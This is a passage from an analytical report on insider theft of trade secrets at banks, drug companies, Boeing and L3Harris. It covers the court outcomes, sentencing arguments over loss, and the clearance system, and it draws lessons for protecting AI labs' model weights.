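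At his trial Agrawal admitted taking the code but said he had first meant to work on it at home for the bank. The judge told the jury that this was no defense if he later decided, while he still had the pages, to use them for himself. The instruction suits insider cases because employees often take work home legitimately and change their minds afterwards. The jury convicted him under the same two Acts as Aleynikov, and he received concurrent sentences of 36 months on each count.

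On appeal, all the judges agreed that printed code was a stolen good. They split on the Economic Espionage Act, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Second Circuit Affirms Conviction for Theft of Computer Code* (2013). The majority distinguished the case from Aleynikov's by treating the traded securities, rather than the trading system, as the product in commerce. It found the code clearly related to those securities because it had no other use. The dissenting judge thought the earlier decision ruled this out. The law firm Orrick concluded in *Printing Hard Copies of Stolen Source Code* (2013) that printing the code had made the difference between freedom and prison. That is fair, since the stolen-goods count alone would have kept Agrawal in prison.

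Yihao Pu copied files from two employers, one of them Citadel. He used the software to trade on his own account rather than taking it to a competitor, and lost about $40,000. According to Justia's summary of *United States v. Pu* (2016), people who steal this kind of data normally sell it or go to work for a company that will use it. Pu pleaded guilty and received a 36-month sentence, based partly on a finding that he had intended to cause a loss of $12 million.

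That figure was what the two firms had spent on developing their trading systems, according to Courthouse News. In 2016 another federal appeals court threw out the sentence because no evidence showed that Pu had meant to cause his employers that much loss. They still had their software, and he had not tried to sell it. A similar argument could arise over stolen model weights, because the cost of a training run is easy to state but may not reflect the loss the thief intended.

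### Jane Street: a strategy without a file

In April 2024 the trading firm Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium Management and two traders, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, who had left Jane Street for Millennium earlier that year. The dispute was over knowledge of an options-trading strategy, which the traders could carry in their heads. Jane Street said it had earned about $1 billion from the strategy in 2023 and that its profits fell sharply once Millennium began to compete. The traders replied that they were using their own skill and experience.

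The judge refused to order an immediate stop to the trading. The parties settled in December 2024 on undisclosed terms, so no court decided how much of the traders' knowledge belonged to Jane Street. A criminal case would also have been hard to prove. A jury could look at Agrawal's thousand pages and compare Aleynikov's files with Goldman's, but it would have no equivalent way to compare what a trader learned at one firm with what he later did at another.

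The lawsuit also made some of Jane Street's secrets public, as lawyers revealed at a hearing that the strategy involved options in India. India's market regulator began investigating the firm's trading, and in July 2025 it temporarily barred Jane Street from the market and seized more than $500 million in what it called unlawful gains. Jane Street denied manipulating prices. A company that suspects a former employee therefore has to consider what a trial would make public.

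AI researchers who change employers resemble the Jane Street traders more than Aleynikov, because an important training method can be short enough to remember. But a lab would have more trouble noticing the loss than Jane Street did. A trading strategy earns less when a competitor also uses it, so Jane Street saw its profits fall within weeks. A rival lab's model could improve because of a leaked method, an independent discovery or more chips.

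### When the copying happens and what catches it

Aleynikov, Agrawal and the Jane Street traders were all leaving for jobs at competitors. Money from the new employer was a strong motive in the first two cases, and Tower even offered a share of the profits from the copies. Pu and Jian Wu of Two Sigma are exceptions. Wu allegedly changed models to raise his pay at his existing job.

Firms often watch employees more closely once they resign. This would have helped with Aleynikov, who accepted Teza's offer in April and uploaded the code in his last hours. It would have been too late for Agrawal, who began printing five days after meeting Tower and five months before he gave notice. To catch someone like him, a company has to monitor everyone who can open its most valuable files. It could also check whether each person should have access to them, because a colleague's mistake gave Agrawal half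 of what he stole.

The blocks at both banks failed because Goldman missed one website and Société Générale missed the printer. A list of approved destinations would have been safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it would have blocked any site that nobody had thought about. This would inconvenience researchers at an AI lab, who download and share code all the time, but a lab could apply the rule only to the machines that hold its weights and most sensitive code.

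Investigators got excellent evidence from Goldman's logs, but only after the code had been outside the bank for three weeks. Teza did not have a finished product by then because it still had to build a trading system. A competitor or foreign government that obtained model weights could be running the model within that time. A lab would therefore need an alarm that stops a transfer in progress. Such an alarm would work better for weights than for code because weights are much larger. Aleynikov's two transfers came to less than 20 megabytes, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take up about 100,000 times as much space.

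## GSK and Genentech: scientists who copied drug research

A competitor could have put Goldman's trading code to use within months. Stolen drug research takes far longer to profit from, because a medicine can't be sold until it has gone through trials, a regulator has approved it and a factory can make it reliably. Two American cases give some evidence of how well that delay protects a drug company, and neither theft put a drug on the market. Yu Xue, a scientist at the British company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), sent research on cancer drugs to a start-up she part-owned in China. Xanthe Lam, who worked at the Californian company Genentech for about thirty years, helped a Taiwanese firm copy four of its medicines.

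### Renopharma

Xue joined GSK's research site at Upper Merion, near Philadelphia, in June 2006. She worked on monoclonal antibodies, proteins designed to attach to one particular target in the body. Her main target was HER3, a receptor that some cancer cells carry in excess.

In July 2012 Xue set up a company called Renopharma with two friends, Tao Li and Yan Mei. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* of January 2016, Xue held 30% of the shares and Li and Mei held 21% each. Li wrote that Renopharma would begin by selling antibody design services and develop its own drugs later. Xue kept her job at GSK. When her twin sister asked whether she would resign, Xue said no and explained, "This is why I am the core figure."

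Local governments in China gave Renopharma almost two million yuan (about $300,000) and free laboratory space. Prosecutors still charged the group with ordinary trade secret theft under section 1832, not economic espionage under section 1831.

Xue usually emailed documents from her GSK account to her private one and then forwarded them to her partners. She also copied files to a thumb drive. GSK banned both practices, made staff sign its code of conduct every year, and displayed a warning whenever they logged on. These measures helped prove that the documents were secret, but Xue still sent the emails over several years.

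Messages quoted by prosecutors suggest that the group understood the risk. In July 2012 Xue told Li that sending certain data from GSK was too dangerous and that she would use her own computer. One Renopharma document included the note "Be careful, GSK data." In April 2013 Li sent Mei news that a researcher in Wisconsin had been charged with stealing a cancer compound, and Mei replied that it sounded scary. Nine days later, Xue emailed another GSK document to herself.

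She took about 200 documents. Some described particular drugs, including the HER3 antibody and about a dozen other products in development, not all of which she was working on. Others described GSK's platforms, its standard procedures for developing and making many different antibodies. One set of training slides explained how to purify an antibody after growing it in large vats of cells, which leaves it in a mixture that a GSK scientist compared to "sewer sludge." A start-up could use a platform without ever copying a GSK drug, and in this respect a platform resembles a training method at an AI lab.

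Relatives took part too. Lucy Xi, Mei's wife and a GSK scientist, sent him a company document on antibody quality with the subject line "a good paper to read." Xue's twin sister agreed to hold some of the expected profits in her name. Their brother Gongda, a cancer researcher in Switzerland, exchanged confidential files with Xue while setting up his own company.

The FBI arrested Xue and Li in January 2016, and a grand jury indicted five people on 43 counts. In 2018 Xue and Li each pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to steal trade secrets. In return, prosecutors dropped the other counts and agreed to cap her sentence at ten years and his at seven. Xi and the twin sister also pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Gongda Xue in 2022. At that time Mei was a fugitive in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Swiss Scientist Convicted by Federal Jury of Conspiracy to Steal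 Trade Secrets*.

### A billion dollars or nothing

Federal sentences for theft depend heavily on the victim's loss. The sentencing guidelines, which advise judges without binding them, raise an offense's seriousness as the loss grows, by up to 30 levels for a loss above $550 million. GSK had suffered no financial loss, as both sides agreed, because it still had its research and Renopharma had sold nothing based on it. But the commentary to the guidelines also counts intended loss, which it defines as the financial harm the defendant "purposely sought to inflict."

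Prosecutors told the trial court that the intended loss was more than $550 million, and their economist put it above $1 billion. They based their figures on what GSK had spent to develop the information and what a buyer would pay for it. The defense said the intended loss was $0. On the prosecutors' calculation, the sentencing guidelines recommended life imprisonment for both defendants, although the plea agreements ruled that out. With no loss, the guidelines recommended 12 to 18 months for Xue.

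In *United States v. Xue* (E.D. Pa. 2020), Judge Joel Slomsky set the loss at $0, while conceding that the outcome might "seem discomforting." He reasoned that prosecutors had shown what the information was worth, but not that Xue and Li wanted GSK to lose that amount. He found that they had not used the secrets to develop competing drugs or attract investors, and he dismissed Renopharma's optimistic financial statements as puffery. He also thought the defense had rebutted the prosecutors' valuation, so the prosecutors would have lost on that ground anyway. Xue received eight months in prison, and Li received the 59 days he had already served.

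Prosecutors appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, arguing that a company loses something valuable as soon as a would-be competitor has its secret. In *United States v. Yu Xue* (2022), the court ruled that the sentencing guidelines count only harm measurable in money, and that a risk of future losses does not prove that anyone intended them.

The prosecutors next argued that a thief who plans to profit from a secret must also plan to harm its owner. The judges agreed that a thief's hoped-for gain can be evidence of intended harm, and that Slomsky was wrong to the extent that he had treated it as irrelevant, but they accepted his view that the evidence in this case was too weak. Xue's guilty plea did not settle the matter either, because the injury that section 1832 requires need not be financial.

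Prosecutors also warned that, on this reasoning, no trade secret thief would ever face a longer sentence for intended loss. Defense lawyers replied that a thief still might for publishing the secrets online or using them to compete directly with the owner. An engineer who took model weights to a rival lab would resemble the thief who competes with the owner.

The judges adopted the approach of the appeals court that had thrown out Yihao Pu's sentence for copying trading software. That reading follows the wording of the guidelines, but it can lead to a shorter sentence when a thief is caught early, because investigators will have less evidence of the harm the thief meant to cause. By contrast, Yu Zhou, a hospital researcher in Ohio who conspired to steal research secrets and sell them in China, got 33 months and had to pay more than $2.6 million in restitution, according to the U.S. Department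 of Justice's *Hospital Researcher Sentenced to Prison for Conspiring to Steal Trade Secrets*.

GSK received no restitution. Prosecutors had asked the court to make the defendants pay nearly $400,000 of GSK's legal costs, but Judge Slomsky found the summary of the bills too vague, according to Fierce Pharma's *GlaxoSmithKline gets no payday from high-profile trade-secrets theft case*.

Copied research can be valuable enough for a conviction and still add nothing to the sentence. ArentFox Schiff, the law firm that defended Xue, maintained that most of the information was public and had no real value. Her brother made a similar argument when he appealed his own conviction, and the Third Circuit rejected it in *United States v. Gongda Xue* (2023). The court held that a document can contain a trade secret even if much of it is public. It also held that it made no difference that he had gained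 nothing, because secrecy only has to be valuable to the owner, and early research gives a company a "head start" on its competitors.

### What drug companies patent and what they hide

A drug company has to choose between patenting a discovery and keeping it secret. A patent normally lasts 20 years from the filing date. A secret never expires, but unlike a patent it gives no protection against a rival who makes the same discovery independently.

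Companies almost always patent the molecule itself, because anyone can buy and analyze it once it is on sale. Prosecutors alleged that Xue's group planned to patent some of GSK's unfinished products before GSK could. GSK might then have lost the rights to its own work.

The choice is different for the manufacture of biologics, which are drugs made by living cells. Engineers insert the gene for a protein into cells, pick a cell that makes the protein well, and grow that cell's descendants, known as a cell line, in tanks of nutrients. They then separate the protein from everything else in the tank. A rival can buy the finished drug but can't see how the engineers selected the cells, what they fed them or how they removed the impurities. Small changes in these conditions can alter the sugars attached to the protein, which can change how the drug works.

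| Part of an antibody drug | Usual protection | What a rival can learn from a purchased vial |
|---|---|---|
| The antibody | Patent | Its structure |
| Cell line | Mostly secrecy | Little beyond the protein that the cells make |
| Growing conditions | Mostly secrecy, some patents | Indirect clues, such as the sugars on the protein |
| Purification steps | Mostly secrecy | Traces of remaining impurities, at most |
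| Test methods and acceptable ranges | Secrecy, though regulators see them in confidence | How the drug measures up in the rival's own tests |

A company that patented its whole process would have to publish it, and would then have trouble proving that a rival was using it, because outsiders can't see inside the rival's factories. A patent involving a cell line can also require the company to deposit a sample, which others may obtain once the patent is granted.

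Some companies do patent parts of the process. The *CareFirst SJ Order* (2025), a ruling in a lawsuit against Johnson & Johnson, describes four patents on the nutrient mixtures in which cells grow. Johnson & Johnson acquired them when it bought Momenta, which had planned to use the technology to copy other companies' biologics. A patent makes more sense for a technique that many manufacturers could use and might discover for themselves.

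### Thirty-one years at Genentech

A biosimilar is a copy of a biologic, roughly the equivalent of a generic pill. Since 2010, US law has allowed biosimilar makers to rely on much of the original company's clinical testing. Their main task is to match the original product closely, so the original company's manufacturing process and tests are especially useful to them.

Racho Jordanov and Rose Lin both worked at Genentech for more than twenty years before founding JHL Biotech, based in Zhubei, Taiwan. JHL set out to copy the cancer drugs Rituxan, Herceptin and Avastin, and the cystic fibrosis drug Pulmozyme. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2021) of the two founders alleges that JHL obtained thousands of confidential Genentech documents.

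Xanthe Lam joined Genentech in 1986 and became a principal scientist in formulation, the work of keeping a drug stable in storage. From 2013 she secretly led JHL's formulation work while employed full-time at Genentech. JHL paid her through her husband Allen, a former Genentech employee. JHL staff were told to call her "Allen Lam" and write to her at his email address, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Genentech Principal Scientist And Her Husband Convicted Of Crimes*.

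Besides passing on documents, Lam taught JHL's scientists in weekly Skype calls, according to Genentech's lawyers in BioSpace's *JHL's Judas Kiss*. Controls on copying files would not have stopped those lessons. She also let James Quach, a former colleague who had become a JHL consultant, use her login. He downloaded hundreds of documents to a USB drive, according to The Center for Biosimilars' *Judge Grants Preliminary Injunction in Biosimilar Trade Secret Case*.

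Most of the secrets in the case were mundane, such as step-by-step tests of Rituxan's purity, a reference document for growing the cells that produce Herceptin, and a study of whether Pulmozyme keeps in disposable plastic bags. The indictment lists documents and procedures but no living cells, so JHL still needed its own cell lines. But it could skip many experiments that Genentech had already paid for. Prosecutors estimated that Genentech had spent at least $120 million on the technical development of the four drugs, not counting early research or clinical trials.

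In 2016 an anonymous tip led Genentech to search its routine backups, where it found copies of folders labeled "JHL" from Lam's hard drive. The backups had preserved the evidence, as Goldman's had preserved Aleynikov's commands, but nobody had a reason to look until the tip arrived. Lam kept working there for about six months, unaware that the company knew, while the government obtained a search warrant. The delay helped the investigation, but it meant Genentech kept employing someone it knew had stolen from it. The company dismissed her in 2017.

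In October 2018 prosecutors announced charges against the Lams and two others, and Genentech sued JHL. Genentech's *Amended motion* (2019) asked the court to stop JHL from making, testing or selling its copies. BioCentury's *Judge grants Genentech some relief as JHL trade secret case moves forward* (2019) reported that the judge granted some of what Genentech wanted but declined to halt development. By then JHL had reached phase III trials, the last and usually largest stage of testing before a company applies for approval. In August 2019 JHL settled the lawsuit and agreed to destroy the cell lines and abandon all four copies after about six years of work.

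JHL cooperated with prosecutors for nearly three years and avoided charges. The Lams pleaded guilty in 2021 and each received six months in prison and a fine of more than $10,000. Jordanov and Lin each received a year and a day, according to Fierce Pharma's *In trade secrets case, ex-Genentech staffer and husband get 6-month prison sentences*. These sentences were close to Xue's, even though JHL had used what it took for years and the trial judge found that Renopharma had not used what it took.

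Law360's *Recent Trade Secret Cases Show Sentencing Disparities* compared the JHL chief executive's sentence in a case "exceeding $101 million" with the ten months given to a former Florida teacher who had conspired to steal exam questions and owed $135,000 in restitution. According to San Jose Inside's *Former JHL Biotech Execs Sentenced for Stealing Trade Secrets Exceeding $101 Million*, the $101 million was the amount that the French drug company Sanofi had invested in JHL without knowing about the theft. It did not measure the value of Genentech's secrets, which complicates the comparison.

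### Pfizer and Eli Lilly

Pfizer discovered a suspected theft much sooner. In November 2021 it sued Chun Xiao Li, an employee in California who was about to leave for another biotechnology company. Pfizer alleged that she had uploaded more than 12,000 files to a personal online storage account over a few days in October, some of them about its Covid-19 vaccine. Pfizer had software that flagged such uploads, and the company confronted her within days. According to the complaint, she then gave Pfizer a decoy laptop instead of the one she had used. The same software might have been less effective against Xue, because a few emails a month are much harder to spot than a sudden upload of thousands of files.

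Suspicions of theft can also be wrong, or at least impossible to prove. In October 2013 federal prosecutors in Indiana charged Guoqing Cao and Shuyu Li, two former Eli Lilly scientists, with passing secrets supposedly worth $55 million to a Chinese competitor. The prosecutors dropped every charge in December 2014. The Justice Department had a series of similar setbacks in cases against Chinese American scientists before Xue's guilty plea, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese American scientist admits plot to steal GlaxoSmithKline's trade secrets* (2018). Drug cases are difficult partly because published science and company secrets often appear in the same document, so an outsider can't easily tell whether an email contains anything its author wasn't free to share.

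### Paid before approval

Long development times gave Genentech a chance to recover. JHL had been working on its copies for about three years when the tip came in, and for six when it destroyed them, and it never sold one. If JHL had won approval first, Genentech would have had to fight a finished product in Taiwan and mainland China. Regulators add to the delay, although they check whether a drug is safe and effective, not who owns the research behind it. They ask for detailed records of how a company makes its drug, and a company that relied on stolen methods has to either hand over records of those methods or invent records.

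Patents also limit the reward for theft. Once GSK holds a patent on an antibody, someone who steals its research can't lawfully sell the antibody in any country where the patent is in force. The protection is weakest before the company files and after the patent expires. Xue took candidates that GSK had not yet filed patents on, while makers of biosimilars prepare to sell their versions once patents expire. The process for making Rituxan was still worth stealing more than fifteen years after the drug went on sale in 1997.

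But a thief can make money before selling any drugs. By the prosecutors' account, Jordanov received more than $30.4 million in pay, shares and benefits from JHL, and Lin more than $22 million. The company's market value peaked at about $916 million in December 2015, when its copies were still years from approval. Investors pay for progress in drug development, and stolen documents can make a company appear to progress quickly. The wait for approval therefore protected Genentech's sales much better than it deterred JHL's founders.

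A frontier AI lab would have less time than a drug company to respond to a theft, because the thief could run stolen model weights without a clinical trial, a factory or, in most countries, a regulator's approval.

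## Boeing: a cleared engineer and decades of documents

GSK and Genentech had to decide for themselves which scientists to trust. At defense contractors, the government also assesses employees who handle classified information, and they need a security clearance that lets them see secrets up to a stated level. Dongfan "Greg" Chung, an engineer on the Space Shuttle, held a Secret clearance from 1973 to 2002 and sent technical information to China during those years. When federal agents searched his house in Orange, California, in September 2006, they found more than 300,000 pages of his employers' documents.

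### Twenty-four bomber manuals

Chung, who came from China and became an American citizen in 1972, spent his whole career in aerospace. He worked for Boeing and McDonnell Douglas before joining Rockwell International in 1973, where he calculated the stresses on the front section of the Shuttle's fuselage. Boeing bought Rockwell's space division in 1996.

In 1979 Chung sent a professor in Harbin some course materials, a book and magazine articles, and wrote that he wished to contribute to the Four Modernizations, China's program for improving its military and other industries. The professor later said that all of the material had been published, and that Chinese intellectuals everywhere used the phrase without meaning to support the government. That may well be true of the 1979 letter, but it does not explain Chung's later conduct.

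In 1985 he agreed to give technical talks in China for a state-owned aircraft company. He offered to cover the Shuttle, although he acknowledged in writing that information about it was "classified as secret." During the trip an aircraft factory in Nanchang gave him a list of more than 45 technical questions, some about American military aircraft. He sent answers after he got home. He supplied 27 manuals, 24 of them from Rockwell's B-1 bomber division, through an official at the Chinese consulate in San Francisco.

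Gu Weihao, an official in China's aviation industry, then became Chung's main contact. In a May 1987 letter, Gu asked for information on airliners and the Shuttle and offered to pay for a trip to Guangzhou. He suggested that an art academy invite Chung's wife, an artist, so that Chung could travel as her companion. He also told Chung to pass information through Chi Mak, an engineer at another defense contractor, because that channel was "much safer than others."

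Gu made his last known request in 1988 and said he had retired by 1992, but Chung kept collecting documents. In 2001 he lectured on the Shuttle at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. The next year Boeing moved part of the Shuttle program to Houston, and Chung declined to go. Between learning that he would lose his job and leaving for another visit to China, he printed 514 documents from the Shuttle Drawing System, a restricted database of engineering specifications. He used correction fluid to hide user names, dates or other details on many of his copies, and on one he covered a warning that the contents were proprietary.

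Boeing rehired him as a contractor in 2003 to help investigate the loss of the Shuttle Columbia, and that autumn he downloaded more specifications. His clearance had ended by then, but the database required only a password and a work-related need. He spent much of the year indexing the documents on his home computer, and in December he flew to China again. Prosecutors had no direct evidence of what he did there.

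### An old letter in another man's house

The FBI found Chung while investigating Mak, a naval contractor's employee with a clearance who was passing naval technology to China. In October 2005 agents searched Mak's home and found Chung's details in his address books. When they interviewed Chung the following April, he said he had met Mak in 1992 through Gu, whom he described as an exchange scholar.

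In June 2006 agents searched Mak's home again and found Gu's 1987 letter, which showed that Gu had been using Mak to reach Chung five years before the two supposedly met. They also found an unsigned list of requests for American aviation technology, including manufacturing standards for the F-15 fighter. Mak had no access to such material, so the FBI suspected the list was meant for Chung.

Agents began searching Chung's trash, and in August and early September they recovered more than 1,000 pages of Boeing documents, which he had hidden between the pages of Chinese-language newspapers. On 11 September Chung agreed to a search of the house, where agents found about 250,000 pages in binders in an unfinished space underneath. He told them he was planning to write a book and that his supervisor had let him keep the papers. The supervisor did not remember any such request, and had told his engineers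 to store or destroy what they no longer needed.

A jury convicted Mak in 2007 of offenses including conspiring to export defense articles and acting as an unregistered foreign agent. He received more than 24 years in prison, and courts also convicted several of his relatives, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Boeing Engineer Sentenced to Nearly 16 Years in Prison* (2010). Mak and Chung, cleared engineers at different companies, had known each other for well over a decade, and neither employer was in a position to see the connection. The FBI might have had no good reason to search Chung's trash if Mak had not kept a 19-year-old letter.

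### Six documents out of 300,000

A grand jury indicted Chung in February 2008. The law gave prosecutors five years to bring these charges, so they could not charge him for anything he had done before February 2003, including every delivery to China they could document. They relied instead on possession, which lasts as long as someone keeps the stolen material. Each of the six counts of economic espionage under section 1831 concerned a single document he still had in 2006.

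Two of the six documents described launch pad equipment for the Delta IV rocket. The equipment pulls the fuel lines and their support, which weigh more than two tons, clear of the rocket in under a second. Boeing had spent five years and nearly $50 million developing it, and a witness compared the documents to a "do-it-yourself kit." The other four documents concerned a new type of antenna for the Shuttle. NASA never installed it, but Boeing later used the technology in secret military programs.

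Chung chose to be tried without a jury, and the trial opened in June 2009. According to the Los Angeles Times (2009), it was the first economic espionage case to reach trial in the United States. In July, Judge Cormac Carney found Chung guilty on every count except obstruction of justice and called the suggestion that he was just a "pack rat" ludicrous (*United States v. Chung*, 2009). In February 2010, Carney sentenced Chung, then 73, to 15 years and 8 months in prison.

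A federal appeals court upheld the convictions and the sentence but disagreed with part of Carney's reading of the evidence. Carney had found that Chung was still conspiring with Gu and other Chinese officials after February 2003. In *United States v. Chung*, Judge Susan Graber (2011) wrote that nothing showed this, though the evidence did support a continuing conspiracy with Mak. The court accepted that Chung meant the six documents for China because he had sent similar material in the 1980s and had nothing to show for his book. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that China ever received the Delta IV documents.

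Chung also argued that the judge should not have sentenced him under the guideline for gathering national defense information, because he had possessed nothing classified. The appeals court held that defense information need not be classified or held by the government, provided it is not public. The judge could use this guideline because Chung's convictions included acting as a foreign agent. It starts at level 30, while the guideline for trade secret theft starts at level 6 and rises with the financial loss. An argument about loss like the one that helped Yu Xue of GSK therefore could not shorten Chung's sentence.

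But the lack of classified markings had affected how the papers were protected long before the trial. Contractors must keep classified papers in approved containers and follow government rules on who may see and move them. Boeing protected its unclassified Shuttle and rocket papers mainly through its own policies and through export controls, which restrict the transfer of technical data to foreigners but do not lead to inspections of engineers' homes. Boeing had guards at the doors, confidentiality agreements and a right to search bags and cars. Staff had to lock up the Delta IV documents at night and could not take them off the site. Chung took the documents home despite these measures, which the courts found sufficient for them to count as trade secrets.

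The 300,000 pages average about 40 per working day over the 33 years from 1973 to 2006, few enough for him to carry out in a briefcase. Colleagues might not have found this odd, because Boeing engineers sometimes took work home for a few days.

### How a person gets a clearance

People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. Their employer first needs a facility clearance, which allows a company to do classified work. Mondaq's law-firm bulletin *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities For Cleared Contractors* (2026) explains that a company can get one only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it. The company can then sponsor employees whose work requires classified access, who are almost always US citizens. RAND divides the process for clearing an employee into a questionnaire, an initial screening, a background investigation, a decision, and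 continued checks.

The questionnaire, known as the SF-86, asks about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use, and arrests. Many questions cover the past seven or ten years. Lying on the form is a crime. If the initial screening finds nothing serious, the government may grant interim access while the rest of the process continues.

Investigators then compare the answers with official records and may interview employers, neighbors, friends and relatives. Some agencies also require a polygraph, according to a former intelligence official in Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. In early 2025, the fastest 90% of first-time Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days, against a goal of 114, according to Alissa Czyz (2026) in *Personnel Vetting*, testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO),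 Congress's audit agency.

A government official called an adjudicator decides the case under 13 guidelines. Three concern loyalty: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, and foreign preference, which means acting as if one favored another country. Seven cover money problems, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, sexual behavior, and personal conduct, which includes honesty during vetting. The last three cover the handling of protected information, outside activities, and the use of computer systems. An old arrest or a debt that the applicant is repaying does not necessarily disqualify them, but adjudicators must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security.

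Most of the guidelines cover weaknesses that a foreign service could exploit or habits that make a person unreliable, and these fit Chung poorly. He was a steady employee, and the rewards Carney described were medals, pins and an invitation to a national celebration. The guidelines on foreign influence and foreign preference fit him exactly, but an adjudicator would have had to know about the letters to see that.

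As a clearance holder, Chung also had to report foreign travel and contacts with foreign officials to the government. His journals record dinners with Chinese consuls and visits from Gu, who stayed with him in 1991. Carney made no finding on whether he reported any of them. Reporting duties do little to expose someone who keeps quiet, but they give honest employees a reason to mention an awkward approach and give the government an easy ground for action when it catches a dishonest one.

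For decades the government reinvestigated clearance holders at fixed intervals, typically every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret, the level Chung held. Continuous vetting replaces these periodic reinvestigations with automated searches of government and commercial records, which send alerts about events such as an arrest or heavy debt.

### What contractors have to do themselves

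Under the government's industrial security rule, 32 CFR part 117, companies with facility clearances must control access to classified papers and store them properly. They must also train their staff and inspect their own security arrangements every year, and tell the government about suspicious contacts, security violations and anything unfavorable they learn about a cleared employee. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) supervises them on behalf of the Pentagon and 35 other agencies.

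Each company must also have an insider-threat program, run by a senior official who holds a clearance. The program has to collect relevant information from departments such as personnel, security and computing, and report signs of a threat. Before they get access to classified information, and every year after that, cleared staff receive training in what to look for. The company must also monitor what users do on its classified computer systems.

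The requirement took effect in 2016, ten years after the search of Chung's house. It addresses a weakness that his case exposed, because one department at Boeing knew he was losing his job, another ran the database, and a third had the right to search his car. If one person had known what all three departments knew, the printing in 2002 might have looked suspicious.

But the rule defines an insider threat by harm to national security, and it covers harm to a contractor's other information only to the extent that it affects the protection of classified material. The Shuttle Drawing System was unclassified, so a company could ignore it and still comply fully. Separate contract terms now require contractors to secure some unclassified defense data on their computers, but these terms are mostly about keeping intruders out. To catch another engineer like Chung, a contractor has to go beyond the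 insider-threat rule and monitor its unclassified engineering databases too.

### Trusted Workforce 2.0

The US government has been rebuilding the vetting system since 2018 under Trusted Workforce 2.0. The largest change, from periodic reinvestigations to continuous vetting, is now mostly in place. By 2025 the government reported that it had enrolled everyone in national security positions in continuous vetting, according to GAO (2025). In May 2026 DCSA (2026) announced that contractors' cleared staff would no longer undergo periodic reinvestigations but must submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. The usual interval for someone with a Secret clearance had been ten years.

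The government is replacing the SF-86 with the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, which the White House budget office approved in late 2023, according to Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024). DCSA began using the new questionnaire only in April 2026 and collected just over 300 completed forms in the first three months. The government plans to use it for all vetting by September 2027.

The Performance Accountability Council, which runs the reform, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that the investigation stage for the most sensitive jobs took 67 days in the spring of 2026, down from 157 the previous summer. Those figures leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The average across all cases was 82 days, and the new target is 45.

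The council nevertheless rated the program's progress on managing risk as "Poor," because improvements to continuous vetting are late. The main cause of delay across the reform is an IT system that the Pentagon began building in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. Czyz testified that by the end of fiscal year 2024 the government had spent $2.4 billion on this system and the old ones it is meant to replace, and that it planned to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. The government has moved the completion date for the whole reform from 2026 to 2028.

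Continuous vetting also creates a lot of work. The number of alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal year 2025. Following up on them helped increase DCSA's unfinished investigations from 101,000 to 121,000 in the spring of 2026. By September, contractors were pressing the agency for figures on how it handles and resolves the alerts (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). Société Générale's experience with Kerviel shows why that request is sensible.

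### What a clearance can and cannot do

A clearance is a judgment about past conduct. It can keep out people with serious unexplained debts, a record of dishonesty or undisclosed ties to a foreign government, if investigators find these problems. It probably also discourages some people from applying, though nobody can count how many. A clearance also creates duties, and breaking them can end the holder's career even when prosecutors can't prove espionage.

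It is much weaker against a person who has a clean record and hides what he is doing. Chung first wrote to Harbin six years after he received his clearance. More frequent checks might have picked up his trips to China, but family visits and conference trips are common, and no database would have listed the binders under his house. Staff who work on insider threats can also pose a risk. Nathan Laatsch, a government employee rather than a contractor, was an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 to passing defense information to a foreign government (Cullum, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*).

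Detection can be much faster when the information is classified and the recipient publishes it. On 23 October 2026 the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, who worked for a contractor and held a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence, for allegedly leaking defense information, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he obtained secrets unrelated to his duties and gave them to a romantic partner who ran an online publication and posted classified material online. In September the partner had published an article claiming to have reported on classified assessments. The AZB's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested Over Alleged Leak of National Defense Information* (2026) reported that the arrest followed a referral from the CIA. No court has tested the allegations.

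If they are true, the clearance did not stop Brinksman either. He was easier to find because an agency could see its secrets on the internet. Gu and his colleagues had reason to keep Chung's material secret, as would a foreign government that obtained an AI lab's model weights.

AI labs are in much the same position as Boeing's Shuttle engineers. Their commercial model weights are valuable, and possibly important to national security, but they are company property, not classified information, so the clearance rules do not cover them. Bringing lab staff into the clearance system would add months to hiring and give the government new grounds for prosecution. But clearance by itself would not have answered the most useful question in Chung's case, which was why an engineer who was about to lose his job needed 514 specifications. Boeing could have asked him, since the database had stamped many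 of those pages with a user name and a time.

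## L3Harris Trenchant, 2022–2025: a manager sells hacking tools

Peter Williams's sale of hacking tools is the closest known case to a theft of model weights. Williams was a manager at Trenchant, a unit of the American defense contractor L3Harris that makes tools for breaking into phones and computers. Between 2022 and 2025 he sold at least eight of its zero-day exploits, or parts of them, to a Russian broker. He needed only a portable hard drive to take them, and the broker agreed to pay more once it had confirmed that they worked. Chung, by contrast, kept binders of paper under his house, and prosecutors could not show that China ever received the last of those papers.

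### What Trenchant makes

L3Harris formed Trenchant in 2018 by buying and merging two small Australian firms, Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs. According to journalist Kim Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, Azimuth made the tool that the FBI used in 2016 to unlock the iPhone of a terrorist in San Bernardino, California. Trenchant's researchers look for flaws in popular software, then write code that uses those flaws to get into a device.

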